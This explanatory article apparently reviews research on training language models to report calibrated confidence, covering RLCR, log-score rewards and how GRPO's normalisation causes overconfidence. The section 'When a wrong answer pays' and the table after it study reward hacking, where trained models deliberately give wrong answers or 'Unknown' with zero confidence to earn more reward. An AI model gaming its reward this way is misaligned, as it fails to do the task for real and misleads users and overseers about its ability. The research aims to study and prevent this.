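| OpenBookQA (new) | 86% / 0.12 | 87% / 0.05 | 91% / 0.08 | 93% / 0.03 |
| OpenAI Moderation (trained on) | 79% / 0.19 | 86% / 0.04 | 89% / 0.11 | 89% / 0.08 |
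| XSTest safety prompts (new) | 80% / 0.19 | 83% / 0.09 | 85% / 0.15 | 85% / 0.10 |

Supervised tuning gave better calibration than GRPO on all four tests, but lower accuracy. GRPO lowered the ECE, but again only by raising accuracy, since average confidence stayed close to 100%. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model barely helped, presumably because the starting model was overconfident too.

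The comparison isn't entirely fair to reinforcement learning, because the supervised models answered immediately while the GRPO models reasoned first, and reasoning alone makes the final token nearly certain. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models, at least 94% gave the chosen answer a token probability above 0.99.

The researchers then replaced the reasoning in a response with reasoning from another question that had led to a different answer. The model switched to the answer in the new reasoning in 92–100% of cases, and was still almost certain of it. So the final token only copies the answer already given in the reasoning. Any doubts the model has will show up in how often separate runs give different answers, which this study didn't measure. The study is good evidence against using a reasoning model's last token to measure its confidence,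 but weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning does to a model's other probabilities.

The modified version trains the decision token separately. The token's target is 100% on the chosen answer if that answer was right, and an equal split between all the options if it was wrong. This helped on every test, but the target is overconfident. For a safe/unsafe verdict with a 70% chance of being right, the target probability for the chosen verdict averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

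### Adding a penalty for miscalibration

Damani and colleagues' solution is Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and earns

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0. The second term is the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

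p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The best report is therefore q = p, and an honest model earns p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 30%, an honest model earns 0.36 for giving the first and 0.09 for giving the second.

RLCR is closely related to the tests that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which penalize mistakes enough that answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above some threshold t. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that encourages both honesty and best effort is a weighted sum of such tests over all thresholds, possibly with a bonus for being right. RLCR gives threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t) and has no bonus. Stating 70% confidence is then equivalent to answering on every test with a threshold below 70% and saying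 "I don't know" on the rest.

### When a wrong answer pays

A strictly proper score guarantees that reporting an honest probability is best for a given answer. Here the model also chooses the answer, so strict propriety alone isn't enough for a score to replace the Brier penalty.

If the reward is only the Brier penalty, with nothing for correctness, an honest report earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right. The model can do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence in it, which earns a perfect score of 0.

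RLCR's correctness term is just large enough to prevent this, but it isn't large enough for the log score. With correctness plus the log score, an honest report earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, again less than the 0 the model would get for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.65, so on any question where the model's best answer is less likely than that to be right, a deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward.

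Under Damani and colleagues' general condition, the reward for correctness must be at least S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) for every p, where S(p, 1) is the penalty for reporting p when the answer is right and S(p, 0) is the penalty when it is wrong. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed reward for correctness is enough.

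Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit this. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on three of their datasets: a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, and two collections of mathematics problems. When the model's chance of being right is below the threshold in the second column, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward on average than an honest attempt.

| Reward | Wrong answer pays below | HotpotQA accuracy (easy / medium / hard) | DeepMath (medium) | BigMath (hard) |
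|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 63% / 43% / 21% | 39% | 32% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | never | 63% / 42% / 20% | 38% | 31% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 50% | 53% / 23% / 10% | 0% | 32% |
| Correctness + log | 65% | 20% / 6% / 2% | 0% | 27% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 1% | 63% / 42% / 21% | 41% | 31% |
| Brier or log alone | 100% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results mostly follow the theory. On HotpotQA, the two faulty mixtures did the most relative damage on the hard questions, where an honest attempt earns the least reward. One model ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But doubling the Brier penalty did no visible harm on the hard BigMath problems, although the model solved only about a third of them. Training may never produce the behaviour that the arithmetic shows would earn the most reward.

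This may be why Damani and colleagues' results with the log score look more reassuring. In a toy task, their model had to guess the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws, and it could decline by giving an invalid answer with zero confidence. When rewarded for correctness plus the log score, it declined nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its calibration was perfect. With RLCR, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the log-score version's accuracy was only 2.6 points below RLCR's, and they found no sign that it was giving wrong answers on purpose. However, they gave it all the relevant paragraphs, and the comparison didn't include the hard questions where Tan and colleagues found the most damage.

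This loophole doesn't exist when a model forecasts whether a given event, such as rain, will happen. The model can't change the part of its score that comes from the event's uncertainty, so the Brier or log score works without a correctness term. The same is true when the model answers yes or no and attaches a confidence, since "no, 40% sure" is the same forecast as "yes, 60% sure" (provided the model can't gain by giving an invalid answer). Open questions, such as who will lead a country next year, do have the loophole, because the model can name someone who certainly won't, with 0% confidence.

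The choice of reward affects calibration even among rewards without the loophole. RLCR penalizes the model by (q − p)² whether it overstates or understates its chances. Tan and colleagues designed some rewards that penalize overstating less and others that penalize understating less. An honest probability is the best answer under all of them, but compared with one another, the trained models mostly erred in the direction their reward penalized less. A developer could use this to offset a known bias.

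### How well RLCR works

The next table compares RLCR with alternatives, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B and using the same HotpotQA training questions. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that reads the first model's response and estimates the chance that the response is right. The "confidence only" version is a correctness-only model trained further with the Brier penalty, applied only to its discussion of its uncertainty and its final confidence number. The "abstain" version earned half a point for saying "I don't know".

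| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | Six unfamiliar tests: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness, then confidence only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 52.8% | 0.25 |
| Correctness or abstain | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
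| RLCR with the log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

RLCR's ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA is about as low as one can measure with 1,000 questions, and the model lost almost no accuracy. The abstaining model was much worse calibrated, because training with a single threshold teaches it only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%.

When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the case for RLCR was less clear. Its ECE was 0.10, the same as the classifier's and well below the 0.26 from training on correctness alone. But the classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, was 78%, compared with 67% for RLCR and 50% for guessing. RLCR's advantage is that it doesn't need a second large model.

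RLCR models also write a paragraph about what might be wrong with their answer before they state a confidence, but this explains only a small part of the improvement. Asking the correctness-only model to write such a paragraph lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the paragraph.

The RLCR model's calibration on unfamiliar tests is worse than the average suggests. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34, so its average confidence was about 46%. On the much easier CommonsenseQA, it was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30, so its average confidence was about 61%. Its confidence was only about 15 points higher on CommonsenseQA, although its accuracy was 79 points higher. The model seems to have learned roughly how confident to be on HotpotQA and stayed near that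 level on other tests. It was still better calibrated on SimpleQA than the correctness-only model, which had an ECE of 0.88, but not on CommonsenseQA, where the correctness-only model's usual near-certainty happened to be close to its actual accuracy.

The gains also vary with the starting model. With OLMo 2, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for correctness-only training. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36, so most of the miscalibration remained. All of these models are far smaller than frontier models. The RLCR runs also left out GRPO's step of dividing by the spread of rewards, a step that can itself cause overconfidence, as the next section explains.

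### A weak reward on hard questions

An honest RLCR model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p², so it gains very little from improving on questions that it usually gets wrong. If its chance of being right on a hard problem rises from 5% to 10%, its expected reward rises from 0.0025 to 0.0100, a gain of 0.0075. Under a correctness-only reward, the gain would be 0.05.

The same problem appears in individual responses. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², a difference of 2q. A right answer therefore earns only 0.10 more than a wrong one at 5% confidence, and nothing more at 0%. A model that has learned to state appropriately low confidence on hard questions gets little extra reward when it solves one.

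A simple remedy is to count correctness twice:

reward = 2 × correctness − (q − correctness)²

The expected reward for an honest report is now p + p². Raising p from 5% to 10% increases it from 0.0525 to 0.1100, a gain of 0.0575, which is nearly eight times the gain under the previous reward. Honest reporting still maximizes the expected reward, because the extra term doesn't depend on q. The drawback is that calibration makes up a smaller share of the total reward. Overstating one's chances by 20 points lowers the expected reward by 0.04 under either version, but the difference in reward between right and wrong answers is now larger. The OpenForecaster team, whose forecasting model a later section covers, compared rewards of this kind on real events.

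The evidence that the weak signal hurts accuracy in practice is mixed. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, gives a right answer at low confidence about half as much as RLCR does. On DeepMath, the model trained with it solved 33% of the easy problems, 23% of the medium ones and 29% of the hard ones, compared with 53%, 39% and 42% after correctness-only training. RLCR scored only one to two points below correctness-only training. These results fit the explanation, but the hybrid did no noticeable harm on BigMath, even on the hard problems. So far, RLCR has rarely reduced accuracy by much. The danger is probably greatest for a model that starts out failing at nearly everything, since it can learn to report low confidence long before it learns to solve the problems.

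### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Another way to stop a model from giving wrong answers on purpose is to train only its confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer first, then treats that answer as fixed and rewards the confidence it states next. This also fixes p, so the log score is safe to use. The reward is ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the method keeps q slightly away from 0 and 1 so the logarithm stays finite.

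On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B from 0.346 to 0.023 and left accuracy at 63%. The untrained model had mostly given confidences of 8 or higher. Training spread them out and raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, which means the model got better at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Because the confidences improved so much while the answers stayed the same, the result suggests that the model already had information about which answers were likely to be wrong but didn't use it when stating its confidence.

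It worked less well on some other models. The ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.09 for Gemma 2 9B, from 0.36 to 0.13 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.53 to 0.15 for Qwen2.5-3B. Results on new subjects were mixed. After training on trivia, Llama's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but on CommonsenseQA it went from 0.28 to 0.29. Its AUROC on CommonsenseQA improved from 0.54 to 0.64, so its confidences became more informative, though their general level was still wrong.

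Reinforcement learning isn't necessary for good calibration on familiar questions. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also used supervised learning to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.019, slightly better than their own method's, but it did worse on both new subjects. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for small models that choose between fixed options. The paper notes that when the right answers are known, one can use a proper score directly as the training loss. This has the same optimum as using the score as a reward, without the noise from sampling responses. The advantage of reinforcement learning is that it can also train the reasoning that leads to the probability.

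Researchers haven't settled whether to train the answer and the confidence together. When Damani and colleagues compared the two approaches on HotpotQA, their "confidence only" version matched RLCR's accuracy but had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that a model already trained only for correctness may be a poor starting point. Bani-Harouni and colleagues started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model, which could explain why training only the confidence worked so much better for them.

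### Several answers at once

A single answer with a confidence leaves out the probabilities of the alternatives. A reader who sees "Smith will win, 40% sure" doesn't know whether the remaining 60% belongs to one rival or is split among ten. Running the model again may produce other answers, but their confidences need not be consistent with each other. Damani and colleagues found that, on unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

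In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty over the three:

reward = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) − ⅓[(q₁ − c₁)² + (q₂ − c₂)² + (q₃ − c₃)²]

where each c is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it isn't. An honest report on an answer with probability p contributes ⅔p + ⅓p². Because the reward adds up correctness but averages the Brier penalties, it also avoids most of RLCR's weakness on hard questions. Raising one answer's chance from 5% to 10% earns 0.036, almost five times as much as under RLCR.

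The table compares this with ordinary RLCR on medical diagnosis (where several diagnoses can be right), HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and short programming tasks. To count right answers, the researchers sampled the single-answer model three times. The last two columns use only one answer from each model. For the three-answer model, this is the first answer it lists.

| Task | Training | Right answers per set of three | One answer: accuracy | One answer: ECE |
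|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Single answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
| Diagnosis | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | Single answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |
| Programming | Single answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Programming | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 |

The three-answer model found more correct answers on every task, and on diagnosis it used 510 tokens, compared with 1,378 for three separate responses. But its first diagnosis was right less often than the single-answer model's, so the single-answer model is better for someone who wants only the best guess at a diagnosis. Calibration was excellent on diagnosis and poor on programming, where both models were still far too confident.

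Having the model give three answers made its calibration much worse on HotpotQA. Puri and colleagues found that the model strongly tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although fewer than 30% of its sets of answers contained the right one. Lower confidences would have earned more reward, but the model apparently produced them too rarely during training for the reward to reinforce them. The same tendency would make forecasts worse whenever the model's list omits the eventual outcome, for example when an unlisted outsider wins an election.

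## Why can training with a correct reward still produce overconfidence?

An honest probability gets the best average reward under the Brier and log scores. But training makes many small updates, each based on only a few sampled responses and whichever outcome occurred. The algorithm that turns rewards into updates can therefore make a model overconfident even when the reward is well chosen. Standard GRPO, for example, can push a model's forecasts to 99% when the honest answer is 70%, even though 70% would get a better average score.

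### From a reward to an update

GRPO is a policy-gradient method. The "policy" is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. One round of training on a forecasting question goes as follows:

1. The model samples several rollouts, each with its own reasoning and its own probability for the event.
2. The training program scores each probability against the outcome. This score is the rollout's reward.
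3. It subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect on this question. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A larger advantage means a larger adjustment.

In symbols,

update = average of (advantage × ∇ ln π)

where π is the probability the model gives to the whole rollout, and ∇ ln π is the direction in which changing the parameters raises ln π fastest. Since ln π is a sum over tokens, GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a rollout, whether or not that token helped the forecast.

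The baseline reduces noise. Brier rewards are never positive, so without a baseline every sampled response would become less likely, and good ones would gain only because bad ones lost more. Subtracting the same number from all the rewards doesn't change the average update, because making one response more likely takes probability away from the others, and these effects cancel on average over the model's own samples.

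Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and four rollouts forecast 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The table uses the Brier reward, with the group's mean reward as the baseline. The last column averages the two advantages, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
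| 60% | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 |
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 |
| 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 |

If the event happens, the update reinforces the 90% forecast most, and if it doesn't, the 60% forecast. The honest forecast of 70% gets the most reinforcement only over many such questions, because the rarer outcome produces larger advantages. Standard GRPO removes this difference in size.

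### Four estimates of the advantage

The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

| Algorithm | Advantage of a rollout |
|---|---|
| PPO | reward − reward predicted by a second model |
| RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) | reward − mean reward of the other rollouts in the group |
| GRPO | (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε) |
| GRPO without standard-deviation normalisation | reward − mean reward of the group |

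PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict the reward, which takes extra memory and computing. The critic also has no access to the outcome. In the example, a perfect critic would predict a reward of −0.225, so when the event happened, all four rollouts would get positive advantages, including the 60% forecast. The effect averages out over many questions, but it adds noise.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which, like RLOO, replaces the critic with a comparison between rollouts. All the rollouts for a question are scored against the same outcome, so subtracting the group's mean reward removes the effect of luck common to all of them.

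GRPO's mean includes the rollout's own reward, whereas RLOO's doesn't. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a two-line proof that this only shrinks every advantage to (G − 1)/G of RLOO's, where G is the number of rollouts. With four rollouts that is three quarters, and a higher learning rate makes up for it. The division by the standard deviation is therefore the only step in GRPO's advantage that can change what the model learns to aim for. (The ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

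### What the division did in experiments

Bereket and Leskovec compared the four algorithms on a task with known probabilities. They randomly assigned 10,000 yes/no questions to 20 categories, gave each category a probability of "yes", and drew each question's answer using its category's probability. In place of a language model, they trained a table of adjustable numbers that took a question's category as input and picked one of 99 forecasts, from 1% to 99%. The reward was the log score.

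They then trained a real model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of biological experiments. The data came from a study that used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to turn down about 2,000 genes one at a time. Each question named a gene and described a pattern of gene activity using 15 marker genes. The model had to estimate the probability that turning down the gene would strongly affect the pattern. Strong effects are rare, but the researchers selected equal numbers of cases with and without them. The test questions covered genes whose experiments weren't in the training data.

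| Algorithm | Synthetic: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | CRISPR: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without normalisation | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the synthetic task, the model trained with GRPO came to forecast 99% for every category with a rate above one half and 1% for every category below it. A model that gives only those two forecasts and is right 75.1% of the time has an ECE of 0.99 − 0.751 = 0.239, which is exactly the published figure and confirms how complete the collapse was. On the CRISPR task, the same behaviour would give an ECE of about 0.32, and the GRPO model's was 0.292.

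Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The lower AUROC shows that some of the damage is hard to repair afterwards. If a model gives 99% to both an event with a 55% chance and one with a 95% chance, a correction based only on its forecasts will also give both the same probability.

The other three algorithms were about as well calibrated on the CRISPR task as the test could measure. The test had about 1,400 questions with four forecasts each, so even a perfect forecaster would typically get an ECE of roughly 0.03 from noise alone.

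The CRISPR comparison puts GRPO at some disadvantage. For the other three algorithms, the researchers used the version of the model with the best reward on validation questions. For GRPO, they used the version from the same point in training, although its validation reward had started falling early on, because they wanted to see where the model would end up. A developer who stopped training when the validation reward began to fall would have got a less overconfident model.

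Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out clipping as the cause of the overconfidence. Clipping, which PPO introduced and GRPO also uses, limits how far repeated updates on the same batch can change a response's probability. It was a possible cause because it biases the updates. On the synthetic task, they tried one update per batch, where clipping has no effect, and ten updates per batch with either a loose or a very tight limit. GRPO's ECE was 0.239 in every setting, and no other algorithm's rose above 0.008.

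### How the division tilts the target

In the four-rollout example, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't. GRPO divides the advantages by this standard deviation, so it magnifies them about three times as much when the event happens.

| Forecast | Normalised advantage if it happens | Normalised advantage if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
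| 60% | −1.50 | +1.28 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.26 | +0.51 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.62 | −0.39 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +1.14 | −1.40 | +0.38 |

The division moves the 90% forecast from the lowest average advantage to the highest. The honest forecast now has a slightly negative average advantage, so training would make that forecast less likely.

The effect is easiest to understand when the forecasts are close together. Near a forecast of m, the Brier reward pushes the forecast up with a force of 2(1 − m) if the event happens and down with a force of 2m if it doesn't. If the model forecasts 70% for events that happen 70% of the time, the upward push is 0.6 and the downward push is 1.4. They balance on average, since 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42.

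After GRPO's division, upward and downward pushes are equally strong, so seven pushes up and three down raise the forecast, whatever its current value. When the forecasts are closely clustered, the division in effect turns the Brier score into the improper linear score, under which a forecast of 100% earns the highest average reward.

One can also work out which probability the distorted updates aim for. Suppose the event has a true probability of q and the rollouts' forecasts cluster tightly around m, with a standard deviation of s. The rewards then have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − m)s if the event happens and 2ms if it doesn't. Dividing by these changes the relative weights of the two outcomes from q and 1 − q to

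q / (1 − m) for "yes" and (1 − q) / m for "no"

once the common factor 2s drops out. Multiplying both by m(1 − m) and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the probability that now earns the best average score:

target = qm / (qm + (1 − q)(1 − m))

The log score leads to the same target. Its rewards have a standard deviation of about s/m if the event happens and s/(1 − m) if it doesn't, so the weights are proportional to qm and (1 − q)(1 − m).

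The formula is simpler in terms of odds, where 70% is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33:

odds of the target = odds of q × odds of m

If the true probability and the current forecasts are both 70%, the target's odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, which is a probability of 84.5%. Once the forecasts cluster around 84.5%, the target becomes 92.7%, and then 96.7%. Each round multiplies the odds by 2.33 again, so the target keeps rising toward 100%. Forecasts that start at a true probability of 55% also move toward 100%, but more slowly, because each round multiplies their odds by only 1.22. They take 22 rounds to pass 99%, compared with five for the 70% event. If the true probability is exactly 50%, each round multiplies the odds by 1, so the target equals the current forecast even when that forecast isn't 50%.

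This is a worked approximation. It assumes that:

- the forecasts are close together, so that the reward changes almost linearly between them
- the group is large, so that the standard deviation of its rewards is close to the model's true one
- ε is negligible compared with that standard deviation
- every rollout has the same information, so that a single q applies to all of them
- the forecasts reach each target and cluster there before the next round

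Real training recalculates the weights at every update, so the sequence shows the direction of change but not its speed. The formula remains fairly accurate when forecasts are further apart. For the example's forecasts, which have a mean of 75%, it gives a target of 87.5%, and the calculation with the actual standard deviations gives 87.3%. The problem can also appear in small groups. Bereket and Leskovec used only four rollouts per question on the CRISPR task, and when forecasts are close together, the two pushes are equal in a group of any size.

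The distortion depends on what the model currently forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec simulated groups of 1,000 forecasts for an event with a 70% chance of happening. When the forecasts were spread evenly from 1% to 99%, dividing by the standard deviation hardly mattered, because the rewards varied equally under both outcomes. When most forecasts were near 70%, GRPO overrated the more extreme ones, and it overrated them further when most were close to 100%. So the distortion begins once the model has learned which side of 50% an event belongs on, and it grows as training pushes the forecasts further toward the extremes.

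### Why mathematics hides the problem

GRPO became popular for mathematics, where dividing by the standard deviation can't change which answer is best. Each problem has a fixed answer, so whether a rollout is right depends only on the answer it gives. The division changes only how much each problem counts relative to the others.

Bay and Yearick describe the effect for a model that solves a problem with probability p. Without the division, training increases p. With the division and large groups, training increases 2 arcsin √p, a result they take from earlier work. Both quantities are highest when the model always gives the right answer.

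In forecasting, all the rollouts in a group share an outcome that none of them controls, and different outcomes produce different standard deviations. The outcome only has to be unpredictable from the model's input. In the synthetic experiment, each of the 10,000 questions had one fixed answer throughout training, but the input showed only the question's category, which didn't determine the answer. The same problem could affect a model's confidence in its answers to quiz questions. If all its rollouts give the same answer to a question, they are all right or all wrong. A model that is right on 70% of such questions would then face the same unequal weighting as it would when forecasting events with a 70% probability.

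### Several outcomes

*AlphaBet* extends the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k given what the model has read, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the rewards that its forecasts would earn if k happened. In the limit of large groups, normalised updates aim for

target(k) ∝ q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)

with the results rescaled to add up to 1. The target equals the true probabilities only if σ(k) is the same for every outcome. Bereket and Leskovec had derived the yes/no version by ignoring the dependence between a group's mean and its standard deviation, and *AlphaBet*'s proof doesn't need that shortcut.

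The distortion doesn't always produce overconfidence. *AlphaBet* proves that it makes the target sharper, or at least no flatter, if the likelier outcomes have the smaller σ. When that isn't so, the target can be flatter than the truth, or favour a different outcome. Flattening is possible even on a yes/no question. If the true probability is 70% but the current forecasts cluster around 40%, the formula from the last section gives a target of 61%. (This doesn't last, since the target keeps rising as the forecasts do.)

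Probability can also shift towards an outcome just because the rollouts give it similar probabilities. Suppose three candidates have true chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. Half the rollouts give them 56%, 29% and 15%, and the other half give 44%, 31% and 25%. The average forecast is exactly right, but the rollouts differ little on the second candidate, so its σ under the log score is only 0.03, compared with 0.12 for the first and 0.26 for the third. The target becomes 30%, 65% and 6%, which makes the second candidate the clear favourite. The model can move there only if some of its rollouts start to vary in that direction, so the example shows an incentive and doesn't predict where training would end.

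*AlphaBet* also explains why no choice of proper score can fully solve the problem. Suppose a developer doubles the reward whenever the event happens. That makes the score improper, and the best report for a 70% event becomes 82%. But doubling the rewards also doubles their standard deviation, so dividing by it gives the same advantages as before (ignoring ε). The proper and improper scores therefore have the same effect on training, because the division removes the difference in scale that made the first score proper.

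The theorem covers a single update with fixed evidence. In *AlphaBet*'s training, each rollout runs its own searches and may read different articles, and the reward also penalizes badly formatted answers. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the distortion matters for this kind of agent.

### A test on a larger model

*AlphaBet* reports such an experiment with GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, much larger than Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained it on the outcomes of Polymarket events, using groups of 16 rollouts. Four separate runs used either the Brier or the log score as the reward, with or without the division. The table shows scores on later events after 39 training steps, with Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale.

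| Reward | Standard-deviation normalisation | Brier score | Log score | Unusable forecasts (of 3,188) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The division made both scores worse under both rewards. The two normalised models did about as well as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers, which would have earned a Brier score of 0.771. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division seems to have made the forecasts slightly worse, though the difference is within the margin of error. Training without the division improved them.

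The log reward gives a cleaner comparison because, with the Brier reward, the normalised model gave 121 unusable forecasts, each of which received the worst possible score. These account for roughly half of the gap between 0.763 and 0.673. The researchers also compared each pair of models on only the forecasts where both gave a usable answer, and the unnormalised models still had significantly better Brier and log scores.

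On the same forecasts, the models didn't differ significantly in how often the outcome they rated most likely occurred (p = 0.099 with the Brier reward and 0.114 with the log reward). Splitting the Brier score into its parts showed that it worsened mostly because of reliability and little because of resolution. The normalised models' forecasts were also more concentrated on a single outcome. So this model's forecasts became too sharp, as Qwen3-4B's had, although the theorem allows for flatter ones.

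Each setting had only one training run, so the error margins cover the choice of questions but not random variation between runs. Still, the two pairs of runs agree with each other, with the earlier experiments and with the theory. They are also consistent with the extreme forecasts from an early project on real events, which the next section describes.

### The case for dividing, and the replies

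One reason to divide by the standard deviation, despite the harm it does, is that it keeps the training signal from fading when rewards hardly differ. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning tricks for reasoning, makes this argument for cases where successes are rare. If one rollout in eight solves a problem, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.33, and dividing by it triples the advantages.

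*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more developed defence of dividing by the standard deviation. It shows that when the rewards on a problem vary little, the function being maximised also curves little there, so the algorithm can safely take a larger step. The division makes the step larger automatically. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves a better guarantee on training speed with the division than without it.

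Their experiments give this some support. On school mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the version with the division led by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones after 300 steps, though the gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it also did better when the training problems were hard. When the model could already solve most of the training problems, the versions' final results were too close to tell apart.

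These results don't contradict the findings on forecasting, because Ge and colleagues assume that every problem has one correct answer and that the same response always earns the same reward. Under these assumptions, the division changes the size of each problem's update but not its direction. They interpret Bereket and Leskovec's work as showing that dropping the division improves calibration but slows training. In the final CRISPR results, however, the model trained without the division matched or beat the standard one on every measure.

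Even for mathematics, the benefit is disputed. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, which they call a question-level difficulty bias. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), drops this division. It also stops dividing each response's contribution by its length, which had weakened the penalty for long wrong answers. On mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO kept the gains in reasoning and produced much shorter wrong answers. The shorter answers probably result from the change to length. Because both steps were removed together, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the standard deviation alone.

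The extra weight on hard problems can also help. Using success rates on about 216,000 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of the training signal from very easy and very hard problems to 25%, up from 14%. In their simulated training run, GRPO improved the success rate on the hardest problems, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. But the simulation gave each problem its own adjustable success rate, so, unlike in a real language model, learning one problem couldn't help with another.

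*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found hardly any difference between Dr. GRPO and standard GRPO in a small test with a 1-billion-parameter model and short training. Dr. GRPO solved 52.9% and 54.4% of problems in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO.

Some of the apparent benefit of dropping the division may also come from smaller updates. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving it out can shrink the advantages by a factor of nearly 3 in groups of 8, and by up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. Someone who drops the division without raising the learning rate is therefore also training more slowly, and might attribute the result to the wrong change. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists methods that omit the division and keep training stable with clipping, filtering the training data or momentum,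 which smooths each update using earlier ones.

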